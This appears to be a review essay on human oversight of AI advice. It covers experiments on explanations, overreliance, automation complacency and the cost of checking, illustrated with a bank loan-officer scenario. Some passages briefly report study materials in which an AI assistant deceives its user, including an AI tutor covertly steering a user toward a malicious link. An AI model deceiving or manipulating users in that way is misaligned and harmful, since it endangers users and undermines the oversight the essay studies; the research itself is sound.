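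Better writing can probably add only so much persuasion. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were and compared them with predictions alone. Explanations made people rely on the predictions somewhat more but did not substantially change accuracy at any level of persuasiveness. Preliminary evidence suggests that the most persuasive explanations may have diminishing or even harmful effects.

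Another experiment shows how easily such results are overstated. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), Cohen, Kraus, Feng and Bloch found that people corrected 16.2 per cent of an AI system's mistakes when it explained its answers, and 37.5 per cent when it showed only the probability that its answer was right. They called this a "Persuasion Paradox" in the first version of their paper. In August 2026 they replaced that version with one that no longer uses the word "persuasion" and reports that error correction did not differ significantly among the four types of support (p = 0.055).

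A p-value of 0.055 means that differences at least this large would appear in about one experiment in eighteen if the type of support had no effect. That is still some evidence, and it points in the same direction as the results for probabilities among the medical students. But such comparisons depend on wrong answers, and there were again few of them. The revised paper also concludes that no single form of support works for every task, and in some experiments explanations helped people catch errors.

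### Pooled results

In a 2022 meta-analysis, Schemmer and colleagues pooled experiments on decisions made with AI. People who got advice with explanations did better than people with no AI, but no better than people who got the advice alone, so the improvement came from the advice.

A larger meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), covered 370 results from 106 experiments. It compared each combination of people and AI with whichever did better alone. The combinations did worse on average, by 0.23 standard deviations. Whether the system explained its advice made no significant difference. The 0.23 figure measures the shortfall of the whole combination, not the harm done by explanations.

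The bank can't learn what it most needs to know from either result, because overall performance combines cases in which the advice was right with cases in which it was wrong. Given the effects that Khanna and colleagues measured, explanations would improve average performance with a system that is right more than 44 per cent of the time, and reduce it with a system that is right less often. At 44 per cent, the overall effect would be zero even though explanations changed many individual decisions. A pooled effect near zero could therefore mean that people ignore explanations, or that explanations help and harm about equally. To find out which, a meta-analysis would have to pool the results for right and wrong advice separately, and many published experiments don't report them that way.

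### Sessions, error rates and real work

The medical students received wrong recommendations on about one problem in four. A bank would be unlikely to use a credit model that was wrong that often. With a more accurate system, people would accept most advice even without an explanation, so explanations could add fewer correct decisions. People also put less effort into checking systems that seldom fail. We therefore can't rely on the formula for the average if we combine the +6.3 and −4.9 from this experiment with an accuracy of 99 per cent.

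Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions on which the AI advice was always wrong, and allowed them to decline to answer. People with access to the advice almost never declined. They answered correctly about a third as often as people without it, but were nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes made them follow the advice less, but they still declined far less often than people who had no AI. The experiments did not compare advice with and without explanations.

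This is strong evidence that people will follow bad advice even when it costs them money. It doesn't show whether having the advice is worthwhile, because the design leaves out every case in which the advice would have been right. Money also matters when interpreting other experiments. Someone who answers puzzles for a small fee has less to lose than a loan officer who must defend a decision to a manager, and may therefore check less. But a loan officer with forty files to finish by evening may check less than a volunteer with nothing else to do.

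The sessions with the medical students lasted an hour. Over several months, an officer might learn that the panel's remarks about employment history are often wrong and begin to check them, or might stop reading the panel by the second week. Learning from mistakes may also take years, because the bank has to wait to see whether a borrower repays.

The MIT Solve screeners came closest to doing their ordinary work, since they judged real submissions under a real set of rules. Most other participants did a task that the researchers had reduced to a few lines of text and a choice of answers. The medical students, for example, could compare GPT-4o's reasons only with the case description and their own knowledge. They couldn't examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. A loan officer can find errors by comparing a stated income with the payslip, but the students had no similar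 source to check.

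## Experiments on when explanations help people catch errors

Judging GPT-4o's reasons took the medical students about as much medical knowledge as choosing the drug. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that many earlier experiments had this problem. They see overreliance as a choice about effort rather than a fixed defect of human thinking. Accepting advice takes no work, so people check it only when they expect checking to be worth the effort. If an explanation is as hard to check as the problem is to solve, people have no new reason to check the advice.

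### Mazes with the path drawn in

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this view in five maze-solving studies with 731 people. Each maze had four exits, only one of which connected to the start. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was normally right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw an explanation, a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so a person who followed it could catch the error without finding the correct exit.

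The first four studies varied the size of the maze, the form of the explanation and the payment.

| Comparison | Maze size | Acceptance of wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path or suggestion alone | 10 × 10 | No clear difference |
| Highlighted path or suggestion alone | 25 × 25 | No clear difference |
| Highlighted path or suggestion alone | 50 × 50 | Lower with the path |
| Highlighted path or the same path in words ("left, up, right") | 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 | Lower with the highlighted path |
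| Path in words or suggestion alone | All three | No clear difference |
| Bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent for each correct maze | 50 × 50 | Lower with 50 cents |

In the checking rule, (1 − a) × d × L > c, a larger maze raises c, the effort of checking a bare suggestion. It probably also lowers d, the chance of finding the error, because people lose their way. A highlighted path lowers c and raises d, and the bonus raises L, the loss from a missed error.

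In the payment study, about one suggestion in four was wrong. With the 50-cent bonus, a check certain to catch any error was worth about 12.5 cents, or 38 seconds' pay at the usual rate of $4 for 20 minutes. With the 1-cent bonus, it was worth less than one second's pay. Money can't be the only motive, though, because people in the first three studies earned a flat fee and the highlighted path still made them accept fewer wrong suggestions. Some participants said they enjoyed the mazes, which would also make them more willing to check.

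Someone who searches a 50 × 50 maze diligently may still miss the error, so the effect of maze size doesn't by itself show that people choose to rely on the system. The effect of the bonus is better evidence of choice because the bonus doesn't change how hard the maze is.

Some of the results are weaker than they look. The first three studies share the same participants in the highlighted-path group, so if those people happened to be unusually careful, that would skew all three comparisons. The payment study used new participants, though, and again found that the path reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. That sample is too small to rule out that as many as 18 per cent of people would sometimes accept one. The result is also less useful in practice, because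 a program that can colour the illegal part of a path could simply reject the suggestion.

The researchers had expected the highlighted path to reduce overreliance in the 25 × 25 mazes too, and they suggest that these mazes were not hard enough. Their fifth study complicates that account. They offered people 100 credits for solving a maze with the suggestion alone, or fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well, and adjusted the smaller reward to measure how much people would give up for the explanation. People gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path in a 25 × 25 maze than in a 10 × 10 one, although the path had not clearly helped people catch errors in the larger maze. People may value an explanation because it saves them effort, whether or not they use that effort to check the suggestion.

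### Links, documents and contradictions

A language model's explanation rarely contains everything a person needs to check the answer, unlike a path through a maze. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI system, and half of the answers were wrong. The answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong, so participants' own guesses often matched the wrong answers.

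| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. The 4.6-point increase for wrong answers has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is safer to say only that explanations did not reduce agreement with them. Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right answers. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of that reduction.

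Opening the links explains only part of this benefit. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. When the answer was wrong, people without sources were right 19.5 per cent of the time. People with sources were right 37.0 per cent of the time when they opened at least one link and 24.2 per cent when they opened none. They opened a link in a quarter of the wrong-answer cases with sources, and those cases account for about 4.4 of the 7.9 percentage points that sources added. Even the 4.4 points may overstate the effect of reading, because people who open links may already be more careful. Most people who opened a link still got the question wrong, although the pages were real, relevant and generally accurate.

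Contradictions within an explanation were easier for people to use. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent when it did not, though the explanations belonged to different questions, which may account for some of the gap. A reader can spot such a contradiction in seconds without looking anything up. The explanations came from GPT-4o in 2024. A model that writes more consistently would give readers fewer contradictions to notice, even if its answers were wrong just as often.

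Another way to make checking easier is to put the evidence on the same screen as the advice. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people review an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong. Everyone could open two documents inside the task window. One group saw only the verdict and a certainty score. A second group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain.

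Participants used wrong verdicts 35.5 per cent of the time without an explanation, 39.5 per cent with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1 per cent with an explanation of the certainty. These differences could easily be due to chance. But 83 per cent of people without an explanation opened all the evidence documents, compared with 57 and 55 per cent in the two explanation groups. The explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading without measurably increasing accepted errors, though the experiment could have missed an increase of several percentage points.

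One likely reason is that the explanations quoted the documents, so a reader could open the document and find the quoted sentence. For a claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as was used to build it, the explanation quoted a passage saying that a windmill at a good site could do so in three years or less.

These people accepted wrong advice at a low rate, compared with 68 to 83 per cent in the experiment with links. This experiment can't show whether the documents made the difference, because every group had them. Rejecting a verdict was also easier here, because the alternative was to "do more research", which doesn't require knowing the right answer.

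### Showing more of the system's output

Designers can also show people a system's intermediate outputs alongside its recommendation. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* with 240 people who judged whether used-car prices were reasonable. GPT-5.1 assessed each German listing three times, once from the photographs, once from the technical details, and once from both. Everyone saw the recommendation based on both, which was right for 75 per cent of the listings. Half of the participants also saw the two separate assessments and, independently of that split, half saw written explanations.

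| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| With explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Combined recommendation only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate assessments as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations appeared to help people accept right advice and to leave their rejection of wrong advice almost unchanged. Mishra and colleagues warn against interpreting this as better error detection. The results also fit a general increase in acceptance, since the effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, and only a quarter of the decisions involved wrong advice.

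The separate assessments raised acceptance of right advice by a similar amount, but they also significantly reduced rejection of wrong advice. The whole effect came from listings where the two assessments agreed. On those listings, people rejected 37.5 per cent of wrong recommendations when they saw only the combined recommendation, and 25.0 per cent when they also saw the two matching assessments. Participants treated agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had selected the listings so that the system was right equally often whether or not its assessments agreed. The two assessments also came from the same model, so they were much less independent than two appraisers' opinions would be.

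When the assessments conflicted, showing them to people made almost no difference. People rejected 46.2 per cent of wrong recommendations without them and 46.7 per cent with them. The display did not show what a conflict meant for the system's reliability, so people may not have known how to respond to one.

Showing people a second possible answer might make them more cautious. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed 46 people the two answers GPT-5-mini ranked as most likely, each with a short explanation. The questions were among those on which the model was least confident. They included questions about long stories, facts to look up online, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user.

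When the model's own answer was right, people with this help were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 43.5 per cent for people without any AI help. When it was wrong, the figures were 24.6 and 19.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. In those cases people still adopted a suggestion 61 per cent of the time. No group saw only one suggested answer, so the experiment can't show whether adding a second made people more or less careful. The researchers noticed that people sometimes favoured the first suggestion when the second was correct.

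### Making people think before they accept

The designs described so far let people ignore the information they could check. Cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, are steps that interrupt a quick decision and require some thought, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an early test of these steps with AI advice. In it, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI system suggested replacements and explained them.

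Some participants had to give their own answer before they saw the suggestion, and could then change it. Others waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. Taken together, the three designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and its explanation immediately. People still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have decided better alone.

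Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. These designs also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than those who don't, so a bank might see little benefit among the officers least inclined to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that forcing functions also made people accept fewer correct suggestions. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from people becoming more suspicious of all advice, just as explanations can make people more accepting of all advice.

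A 30-second wait on each file adds 20 minutes for a loan officer with forty files. Deciding every file independently takes far longer and gives up most of the time the system was meant to save. But an officer who has already reached a decision can notice a disagreement with the system with almost no extra effort. Noticing a disagreement does not show who is right, however. The medical students in the experiment by Khanna and colleagues had all answered before they saw GPT-4o's advice, and explanations of wrong advice still led many of them to abandon correct answers.

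A more recent experiment used questions about the system's work instead. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) studied 214 people doing writing tasks with an AI system that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, a second considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

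The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to the mental load. Combining the two kinds of question appeared to be ineffective or even harmful. Users thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so their preferences were again a poor guide to what worked. This experiment extends the idea of forcing functions but doesn't replicate the most demanding design from 2021, because it did not ask people to write their own answer first.

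### Does cheaper checking explain the results?

The more successful designs give people something to compare the answer with, and comparing takes less work than doing the task. People can check an answer against the walls in the maze task, and a verdict against the document beside it in the fact-checking task. A person asked about the assumptions behind a writing plan can compare them with the original request. Written reasons for a car's price don't give people anything to compare the price with. Mishra and colleagues cite Fok and Weld (2024), who similarly argue that transparency is most useful when people can use it to confirm or reject an answer.

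The best evidence for this account comes from comparing the highlighted path with the same path described in words. Both contain the same information, but the written version takes much more work to follow. People accepted more wrong suggestions with the written path, so the effort of checking affected how many errors they caught.

Xu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from reading individual questions. Suggestions helped when they directed people to the relevant part of a long story, and did harm when they gave people a way to avoid a tedious task. The researchers formed this interpretation after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested on new questions.

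They also identified 15 questions that most people answered correctly without help, but on which two wrong suggestions misled most people who saw them. Eight of these were factual questions that participants could have looked up, since the rules allowed internet searches. In the wider set of factual questions, every one that people got right and the model got wrong needed only a simple search. If the eight were similar, people skipped easy checks that would have worked.

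The checking rule suggests why, because it depends on people's own estimates of how often the system is wrong. If an explanation halves the effort of checking but also makes an error seem half as likely, both sides of the rule fall by half and the reader has no more reason to check. An explanation that makes an answer easier to verify therefore helps only if it doesn't reassure people by a similar amount. This could also be why adding a paragraph of explanation to the sources undid most of their benefit.

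A check can also be easy but address the wrong question. In another design by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini divided each task into smaller questions and asked people for help with the ones it was unsure about. In one transcript, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned the conversation into ten questions about gardening, none of them about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. People could have checked every answer without getting any closer to detecting the tutor's behavior.

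These experiments also show that an explanation does not have to be faithful to help people catch errors. The simulated system in the maze studies never searched for a path. The researchers drew the path themselves, and it helped because people could compare it with the walls. Kim and colleagues likewise treat a language model's explanation as an argument that its answer is correct, and assume nothing about how the model reached it. Faithfulness does matter when a loan officer wants to know how a model reached its decision, for example whether it used the applicant's postcode.

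### When the user cannot verify the answer

A reviewer with the complete loan file can spot incorrect data but can't tell from it whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. Explanations may have opposite effects on how well people catch data errors and wrong predictions about repayment.

Suppose 100 recommendations are wrong, 40 because of incorrect data and 60 because the model assessed the applicant incorrectly. Without explanations, officers catch 50 per cent of the data errors and 30 per cent of the assessment errors, or 20 + 18 = 38 errors. Explanations might help officers catch 80 per cent of the data errors by pointing to the relevant documents, but also persuade them to accept more of the incorrect assessments, so that they catch only 15 per cent of those. The officers would then catch 32 + 9 = 41 errors. A bank that counted only the total would see almost no change, and would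 not notice that its officers were catching more data errors but half as many assessment errors.

The buyers in the used-car experiment mostly faced the second kind of problem. The right answer was the judgement of three automotive experts, and no detail in a listing could settle whether its price was fair. Participants rejected 30.5 per cent of recommendations, but about two thirds of those were right. Their accuracy ranged from 61.8 per cent with the combined recommendation alone to 66.9 per cent with separate assessments and explanations, below the 75 per cent they would have reached by accepting every recommendation.

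For users in this position, an explanation mainly changes how often they accept the advice, which helps only if the system is more accurate than they are. To judge whether it is, they need to know how reliable the system is on similar cases, which they can't learn from better-written explanations.

The system's own confidence may not show whether its answer is right. On a mixed set of questions, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 80 per cent of the time. On transcripts of possibly deceptive AI assistants, this fell to about 50 per cent, no better than chance, so showing people the model's confidence there would not have helped them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

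Another option is to let people decline the advice without having to supply a better answer. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants could read the documents before deciding whether to do more research, and they chose to do so for 64 per cent of wrong verdicts and 27 per cent of right ones. A loan officer gains little by sending a doubtful file to a colleague who has only the same file and score. The officer would do better to ask the applicant for new information that could show the recommendation to be wrong, such as a year of bank statements.

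## Why people check less as systems get better

An officer who has opened two hundred payslips without finding a mistake has little reason to open the next one, however well the bank designs the panel. Psychologists studied this problem in control rooms and cockpits long before language models existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how, once computers had taken over routine control of industrial plants, the operators mostly had to watch the equipment and step in when it failed.

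Bainbridge argued that operators stop monitoring automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Earlier vigilance studies had found that when very little happens on a display, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on it for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

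The operator may also be unable to check the computer's decisions. A company installs a computer because it decides faster and considers more than a person can, then asks a person to check its decisions. That person can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable, and has to rely on the same judgement that the company thought inadequate for making the decision. Bainbridge concluded that if people have to check the details, the computer must decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient.

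### Watching four gauges

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested the claim about monitoring in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the gauges for malfunctions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a 1992 technical report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, gives the details for 24 people, who appear to be the participants in the first of the study's two experiments.

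Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. When the routine detected one, a red light came on and the computer fixed the malfunction. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted and press a key. For some people the routine caught the same number of malfunctions in every block, either 14 or 9. For the others it alternated between the two.

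People with the alternating routine soon caught more than 80 per cent of the malfunctions it missed. Those with the constant routine caught far fewer, and the difference was significant from the second block onwards. In the last 20 minutes, the routine stopped working altogether. Those who had used the constant routine then improved but did not catch up with the others.

In this experiment, the steadiness of the routine mattered, but its accuracy had no clear effect. Among people with a constant routine, those whose routine caught 14 malfunctions did not differ significantly from those whose routine caught only 9. This result is narrower than the one people often remember, that people stop watching reliable machines. Each condition also had so few people that the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect of accuracy.

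Competing work also affected how well people caught failures. People who only had to monitor the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. The participants with three tasks had instructions to concentrate on steering and fuel. Complacency in this experiment therefore looks partly like a decision about where to direct limited attention, which a loan officer with forty files also has to make.

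### When checking less is sensible

Such a decision can be right. Suppose an error costs €1,000 (L), a check catches half of the errors (d = 0.5) and each check costs €5 of the officer's time (c). The table applies the checking rule, (1 − a) × d × L > c, to two systems. It leaves out correct decisions that officers wrongly overturn.

| | System right 95% of the time | System right 99.5% of the time |
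|---|---|---|
| Expected saving from a check | €25 | €2.50 |
| Cost of a check | €5 | €5 |
| Expected cost per case with checks | €30 | €7.50 |
| Expected cost per case without checks | €50 | €5 |
| Errors that get through per 1,000 cases under the cheaper policy | 25 | 5 |

The break-even accuracy is 99 per cent, so the officer should check every file with the first system and none with the second. When the bank replaces the first system with the second and the officer stops checking, the expected cost per case falls from €30 to €5. The share of errors that the officer accepts rises from half to all of them, which on its own would suggest that oversight had collapsed, but the number of errors that get through falls by four fifths.

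Stopping checks is harmful if the officer overestimates the system's accuracy. Suppose the model was right 99.5 per cent of the time last year, but a recession has changed who applies for loans and lowered its accuracy to 95 per cent. Not checking now costs the bank and its applicants €50 per case, compared with €30 if the officer checks. An officer who doesn't check also gets little evidence that anything has changed. Checking 100 files at random would cost €500 and turn up two or three errors on average at 95 per cent accuracy, but only one error in every four such batches at 99.5 per cent.

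Checking less is also harmful if other people bear most of the loss. If the officer bears only €100 of the €1,000 that an error costs, checking the 95 per cent system saves the officer €2.50 but takes €5 of time. An officer who considers only those two amounts will skip a check that is worth €25 in total.

An average can also hide the files that most need checking. Suppose the 99.5 per cent system makes five errors in 1,000 files, and four of them are among the 20 files from self-employed applicants. Checking those 20 files costs €100 and catches two errors on average, which saves €2,000. Checking the other 980 costs €4,900 and saves only €500. An officer who knows only the average would check none of the 1,000. Checking the 20 files is worth even more if they contain the largest loans.

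Bainbridge's account suggests why people may find it hard to start checking again. People find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use, and they acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. In the checking rule, lack of practice lowers d, the chance of catching an error. If an officer's d has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1 by the time the system's accuracy drops to 95 per cent, a check saves only €5, exactly what it costs. Bainbridge also worried that the operators of the time were relying on skills from years of manual work, which later generations would not have.

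### A better assistant and a worse one

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a working paper from 2022, argues that a more accurate system can lead to worse final decisions. The argument begins with a model of a recruiter who must decide whether a candidate is good. A machine sends a signal s between 0 and 1, and higher signals are more likely for good candidates. If half of all candidates are good, Bayes' rule gives the recruiter this probability that the candidate is good:

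sᵏ⁻¹ / (sᵏ⁻¹ + (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹),

where k is the machine's precision. At k = 1 the signal is useless, and as k grows the machine approaches perfection.

The recruiter can act on this probability or pay a cost C to investigate and learn the truth with certainty. If a correct decision is worth 1, investigating is worthwhile only when the probability lies between C and 1 − C. A more precise machine pushes the probability towards 0 or 1, so the recruiter investigates fewer candidates. Here is the result for C = 0.1.

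| Machine's own accuracy | Candidates investigated | Correct final decisions | Value after the cost of investigating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (k = 1) | 100% | 100% | 0.900 |
| 75% (k = 2) | 80% | 99.0% | 0.910 |
| 87.5% (k = 3) | 41% | 98.4% | 0.944 |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 1.000 |

Final decisions get worse as the machine improves from useless to fairly good, which Dell'Acqua proves is possible. But the value in the last column rises throughout, because the effort the recruiter saves outweighs the extra mistakes. An employer who bears the mistakes and pays the same wage either way may still prefer the worse machine. The result also depends on C. At C = 0.2, final accuracy is slightly higher with the 87.5 per cent machine (96.3 per cent) than with the 75 per cent machine (96.0 per cent).

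The model assumes that effort always leads to the right answer, and Dell'Acqua presents this as a simplification. The assumption matters a good deal for the experiment that followed, because recruiters working without AI were right only 72.3 per cent of the time.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters and asked each to review 44 résumés and decide which candidates were good enough at maths to interview. The résumés came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters worked without AI, and others got recommendations from a system described as right in about 75 per cent, about 85 per cent or more than 99 per cent of cases. The first 12 résumés were for practice, with feedback. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus, up to $20.

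The main analysis leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures below adjust for recruiters' characteristics, and the score in the second row combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it.

| | No AI | 75% system | 85% system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 |
| Recommendations followed | | 53% | 74% |
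| Seconds per résumé | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 |

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the two assisted groups were about equally accurate, and that the better system would have reached 85 per cent if the recruiters had just followed it. Dell'Acqua's own tables show a one-point difference in correct decisions, with a p-value of 0.52, so it could easily be chance. The difference in the confidence score has a p-value of 0.06, or 0.05 with more adjustments. Collins believes that the preregistration gave priority to the confidence score, while Dell'Acqua states that it covered both measures. Either way, the claim that the worse system produced better decisions depends on the confidence score, which only just reaches the usual threshold.

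Collins would take the recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one. That makes sense when reviewers have no information that the system lacks and all errors are about equally serious. It makes less sense for a loan officer who has a payslip that the model wasn't given.

It's also unclear what the recruiters were reacting to. They were told that the better system had been performing "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the worse one had been performing "well" and made "some". Collins suspects that these words mattered more than the percentages. The practice round gave recruiters little chance to judge for themselves, since in eight assisted résumés the better system would make 1.2 errors on average and the worse one 2.

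The difference in time is much stronger evidence that the groups behaved differently. Recruiters with the worse system spent about ten seconds longer on each résumé than anyone else. But those with the better system spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so "falling asleep" describes them poorly. The worse system seems to have made people work harder, perhaps because they had to consider a second opinion they didn't fully trust.

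For oversight, the most important figure is how often recruiters rejected wrong recommendations. Dell'Acqua doesn't report it, but it can be calculated from the other figures, because a yes-or-no decision is correct when the recruiter either accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. Recruiters with the 75 per cent system followed 53 per cent of its advice and got 75.4 per cent of decisions right, so they would have had to reject about 95 per cent of its errors. The same calculation for the 85 per cent system gives about 52 per cent. A gap that large would strongly support Dell'Acqua's theory. However, it is hard to believe that people who got more than a quarter of such decisions wrong on their own rejected 95 per cent of the system's errors, so it would be unwise to rely on the calculation without the underlying data.

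Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the 75 per cent system. But they did worse than beginners with the system that was almost never wrong, because they overruled it more often. A habit of independent judgement can therefore help or harm, depending on how good the system is.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied how readily people accept a chatbot's answers. They gave 1,372 people seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

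Participants could choose to consult an assistant built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one at random, always with a short rationale. In the first of three experiments, people consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". The 79.8 per cent is too high a measure of the assistant's influence, though, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. People without the assistant got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Those with access to it got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to be correct and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong, including the questions on which they didn't consult it. The assistant's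 wrong answers thus lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points over all questions. If the assistant made no difference on questions where people didn't consult it, the drop was about 27 points on those where they did.

People scored just over 51 per cent (the average of 71.0 and 31.5) with an assistant that was wrong half the time, slightly better than on their own. Their confidence rose by more, from 65.3 to 77.0 per cent.

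In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told after each question whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent for people without payment or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers (92.2 per cent, compared with 87.6), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. In the checking rule, payment raises L, and feedback corrects the person's estimate of a. Because the same people got both, we can't tell from this experiment whether payment, feedback or both helped.

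The assistant was right about 50 per cent of the time for everyone, so these experiments show how readily people accept answers, but not how that changes as a system improves. They do suggest how people can overestimate a system. Nobody told the participants that half the answers would be wrong, and those whose everyday chatbot usually solves such puzzles might reasonably have expected the same from this one.

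### Programs that pass their tests

People can also check a lot and still miss an error. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular AI users. One said of repeated success, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others reported checking important work more carefully than trivial work, which is consistent with the checking rule.

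The researchers then asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent, a system that writes and edits code. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others, it contained a fault that made the automatic tests fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. On the last two, it contained a silent defect, which the tests did not detect. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

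Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not resolve the defect, or 79 per cent, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect, so it would have been little help in deciding which programs to check again.

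Most of the misses happened even though people had checked. In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than run the required tests. But in 23 cases their extra checks were only general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 cases people produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not recognise what it meant.

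In the checking rule's terms, these people were willing to accept c, but their checks had a low d. Beginners resolved 17 per cent of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Consistent with Bainbridge's argument, an agent can write code that its user isn't skilled enough to check.

After the first round of three tasks, participants saw how well their programs had worked. In the second round of three, the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Their checks were more likely to address the actual requirements, and they were better at recognising defects they saw, but they did not check more often. Practice may account for some of the improvement, since there was no comparison group without feedback.

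Dissanayake and colleagues also examined whether a visible failure made people more careful on later tasks. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50 per cent) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9 per cent) when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. This might mean that a single success is enough to make people less careful again.

The evidence for this is thin. The 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Between 8 and 75 per cent of people resolved the defect, depending on the task, though the difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for this. However, people also resolved about 39 per cent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so 50 per cent is only a modest improvement. The 9 per cent is more surprising, because a fading warning can't explain why people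 who had just seen a failure would do so much worse than people who had not. The researchers describe the result as suggestive.

### Combining accuracy with explanations

None of these experiments compared people who got explanations with people who did not. The flight simulation had only lights and gauges, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters saw recommendations without reasons. Shaw and Nave attached a rationale to every answer, and the programmers all used the same kind of agent. Only the flight simulation and the recruiting experiment varied the system's accuracy. Any conclusion about how accuracy and explanations act together is therefore an inference from separate experiments, including those that added explanations to advice of fixed accuracy.

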